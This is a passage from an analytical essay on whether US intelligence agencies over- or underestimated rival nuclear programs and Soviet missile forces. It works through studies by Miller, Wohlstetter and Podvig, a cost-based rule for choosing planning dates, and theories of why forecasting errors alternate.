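A third study, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021), examined American agencies' judgments about whether other countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. Miller scored 199 judgments from 1957 to 1966 and found close to 80 percent correct. The errors shifted from mostly overestimates to mostly underestimates. Percentages in the study's online appendix imply that in 1957 and 1958 the agencies made 18 wrong predictions that a country would seek the bomb and 4 that it would not. From 1960 to 1966 the numbers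 were 8 and 13.

Even the later figures show little tendency towards underestimation. The agencies made about twice as many negative predictions as positive ones in those years, so they had more chances to underestimate. About 12 percent of the negative predictions failed, compared with 16 percent of the positive ones.

These studies disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount gave each country a single verdict on its progress, so one notorious exaggeration could outweigh years of sound reporting. Bollfrass counted estimates, and Miller counted judgments about intentions, which are not predictions of how soon a country would have a bomb.

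Easy forecasts also raise the score. Abbot Smith, Sherman Kent's deputy at the CIA, tried to grade the agency's estimates in the 1950s and gave up on a statistical score. Many judgments were so easy, he wrote, that a batting average would be like a major league team's against a "scrub outfit in a sandlot". Miller's perfect scores include Portugal, Romania and Bulgaria, but an agency could be right about all three and still miss the one program that changed its government's plans.

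Smith thought the most important errors in the political estimates on the Soviet bloc came from resistance to the idea that anything there would change. That resistance would make analysts slow to notice both a rival's new weapons program and its cutbacks to an existing one.

### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had never believed in the missile gap, made the best-known case for underestimation. Testifying to the Senate in *The Case for Strategic Force Defense*, Wohlstetter (1969) quoted his own 1956 warning that matching the two sides' planes by number was "not to the point".

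In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter challenged the popular view that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared the forecasts that defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the numbers of missiles and bombers the Soviets later deployed. Of 51 forecasts, each given as a range, the middle of the range was too high only twice, and the top reached the number actually deployed only nine times.

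Wohlstetter's finding disproves the claim that American officials always overestimated, and it is hard to explain as bad luck. But all 51 forecasts describe one Soviet buildup, so they are not independent tests. A forecaster who wrongly thought in 1963 that Moscow would settle for a modest force would have underestimated both land-based and sea-based missiles for several years. Wohlstetter's period also began just after the missile gap proved not to exist. If he had started in 1957, he would have found a mixed record.

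Others have since stretched the result. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites Wohlstetter for the general statement that the United States tended to underestimate Soviet nuclear deployments. The paper defends American nuclear modernization against critics who say it drives arms races. Wohlstetter was more careful in a line the paper also quotes, writing that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and "sometimes even get it right".

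The error soon reversed. From 1974 the Soviets deployed missiles that carried several warheads each, adding about 500 warheads a year to their ICBM force. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections for the mid-1980s were as high as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads. The Soviets ended up with less than half that. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Podvig concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and that the window never existed.

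### Choosing a date to plan for

How far ahead of the most likely date a government should prepare depends on what it costs to be late or early. Suppose each year of being late costs $L$ and each year of being early costs $E$. Let $F(d)$ be the chance that the rival succeeds by date $d$. Moving the planning date back by one day adds a day's worth of $L$ if the rival has already succeeded, and saves a day's worth of $E$ if it has not. The best date is where the two balance:

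$$L\,F(d) = E\,\bigl(1-F(d)\bigr) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(d) = \frac{E}{E+L}$$

If being late does three times as much harm as being early, $F(d)$ is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. The government should then prepare for the 25th percentile of its forecast, the date by which it thinks the rival has one chance in four of succeeding.

Suppose analysts give a rival a 10 percent chance of testing a bomb in year 2, 20 percent in year 3, 30 percent in year 4, 20 percent in year 5, and 10 percent in each of years 6 and 7. If each year of preparing too early causes a loss of one unit and each year of preparing too late causes a loss of three, planning for year 4, the most likely year, has an expected loss of 1.9 units. Planning for year 3, the 25th percentile, has the lowest expected loss, at 1.7 units, compared with 2.3 for year 2 and 3.3 for year 5.

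The rule is only as good as the forecast it is applied to. In 1948, the CIA put the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953, but gave no latest date. If the probability rose steadily until mid-1953 and then fell at the same rate, the 25th percentile was August 1952. A planner who followed the rule would have been three years late, because the Soviets tested a bomb before even the CIA's earliest date.

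Estimators often give ranges that are too narrow. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, though two minutes of training made them noticeably better. They also judged statements to be true too readily. This bias could lead them to overestimate or underestimate a rival, depending on whether the statement they were judging was "China will have a hydrogen bomb by 1967" or "China will have no hydrogen bomb before 1970."

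A sound planning date can also turn into a false alarm when people repeat it as a forecast, even if no one lies. For example, analysts might tell a defense ministry that a rival has a one in four chance of building a bomb by 1952, and the ministry might sensibly decide to have its radar ready by then. If a general then tells a budget hearing that the country must be ready for a bomb in 1952, a senator might tell reporters that the rival will have one that year. By the analysts' estimate, that claim has a three in four chance of being wrong.

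If the date passes quietly, the analysts update their forecast and the ministry picks a new 25th percentile. The chance that three such dates in a row pass without a bomb is

$$0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

So even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the public has a 42 percent chance of hearing three false alarms in a row. If a historian scored the planning dates for 16 well-forecast programs as predictions, about 12 would look like overestimates.

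For numbers of weapons, the same rule, with the same assumptions about the harm from each kind of error, implies that a government should plan for the 75th percentile of the rival's likely force. Robert McNamara went further when he said that a strategic planner "must prepare for the worst plausible case". That was advice about what to build. Using the worst plausible case as an estimate of Soviet forces would normally lead to overestimates, but the actual estimates in the 1960s were too low.

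The best planning date would be the median if the losses from preparing too early and too late were equal. If preparing early leads the rival to speed up, $E$ is larger than the budgeted spending, and the best date moves later.

### Do the errors alternate?

Many of the errors look like reactions to earlier ones. Americans underestimated the Soviet bomb, then overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles. They then underestimated the Soviet buildup of the 1960s and overestimated the buildup of the 1970s.

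Bakich (2019), in *Article Review 119*, summarizes a theory by Cullen Nutt that would explain this. Under this theory, an agency that has recently missed a real program searches more urgently, takes far-fetched possibilities seriously and accepts weaker proof. An agency that has recently raised a false alarm becomes skeptical and demands conclusive proof. A failure has these effects only if both the agency and policymakers admit it was a costly or dangerous mistake.

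Nutt's best evidence comes from Syria. Israeli intelligence had missed Libya's nuclear program, which became public in December 2003, while the CIA had wrongly reported weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Both agencies then had very similar information about a mysterious building in eastern Syria. The Israelis investigated it urgently and in 2007 gave the CIA photographs of a reactor inside. American officials accepted that the building held a reactor but said they had only "low confidence" that Syria had a nuclear weapons program.

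Bakich finds the theory plausible but incomplete. It implies that after the failure to see the threat that led to the attacks of 11 September 2001, American analysts would be quick to believe in links between Iraq and al Qaeda. But the analysts were skeptical, and those who believed in the links were mainly political and defense officials.

Urgency after a surprise explains the older cases only partly. Joe-1, the first Soviet atomic test, should have made the agencies urgent, yet the Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953 surprised Washington too. In 1960 the agencies overestimated Soviet ICBMs while underestimating shorter-range missiles, and a general mood of urgency cannot explain both errors.

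Chance could also produce much of the pattern. From the German bomb to the Soviet warheads of the 1970s, the main errors were an overestimate, an underestimate, two overestimates, an underestimate and an overestimate, so the direction changed in four of five steps. Six flips of a fair coin would change direction at least four times about 19 percent of the time. Adding or dropping a case could easily make the sequence neater or messier.

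One error can also lead to the next through the rival's reaction. Helene Boatner, who ran the CIA's evaluation staff, argued in a 1984 article cited by Marchio that the missile gap had led to a large American buildup, which then spurred the Soviets to speed up and expand their own programs. If so, the overestimates of the late 1950s helped create the Soviet forces that analysts underestimated in the 1960s. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection on the agency's Soviet analysis, says that estimates rarely allowed for American actions changing the threat. Trachtenberg and colleagues doubt that the Soviets reacted much, and quote former defense secretary Harold Brown as saying "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

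Governments have sometimes tried to correct a previous error by choosing different analysts. In 1976, after years of complaints that U.S. estimates of Soviet strategic forces were too low, a panel of outside experts called Team B wrote a rival assessment. Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE* that its members were hardliners, so the panel was likely to overestimate those forces.

The nuclear forecasts Miller studied suggest that analysts can correct an error without making the opposite one. The agencies predicted too many nuclear powers in 1957 and 1958, but by 1960 they had become much more accurate, both when they said a country would seek the bomb and when they said it would not. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures. Satellites do not explain it, because much of the improvement was in forecasts about allies such as Italy, Japan and West Germany, which the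 new satellites were not photographing.
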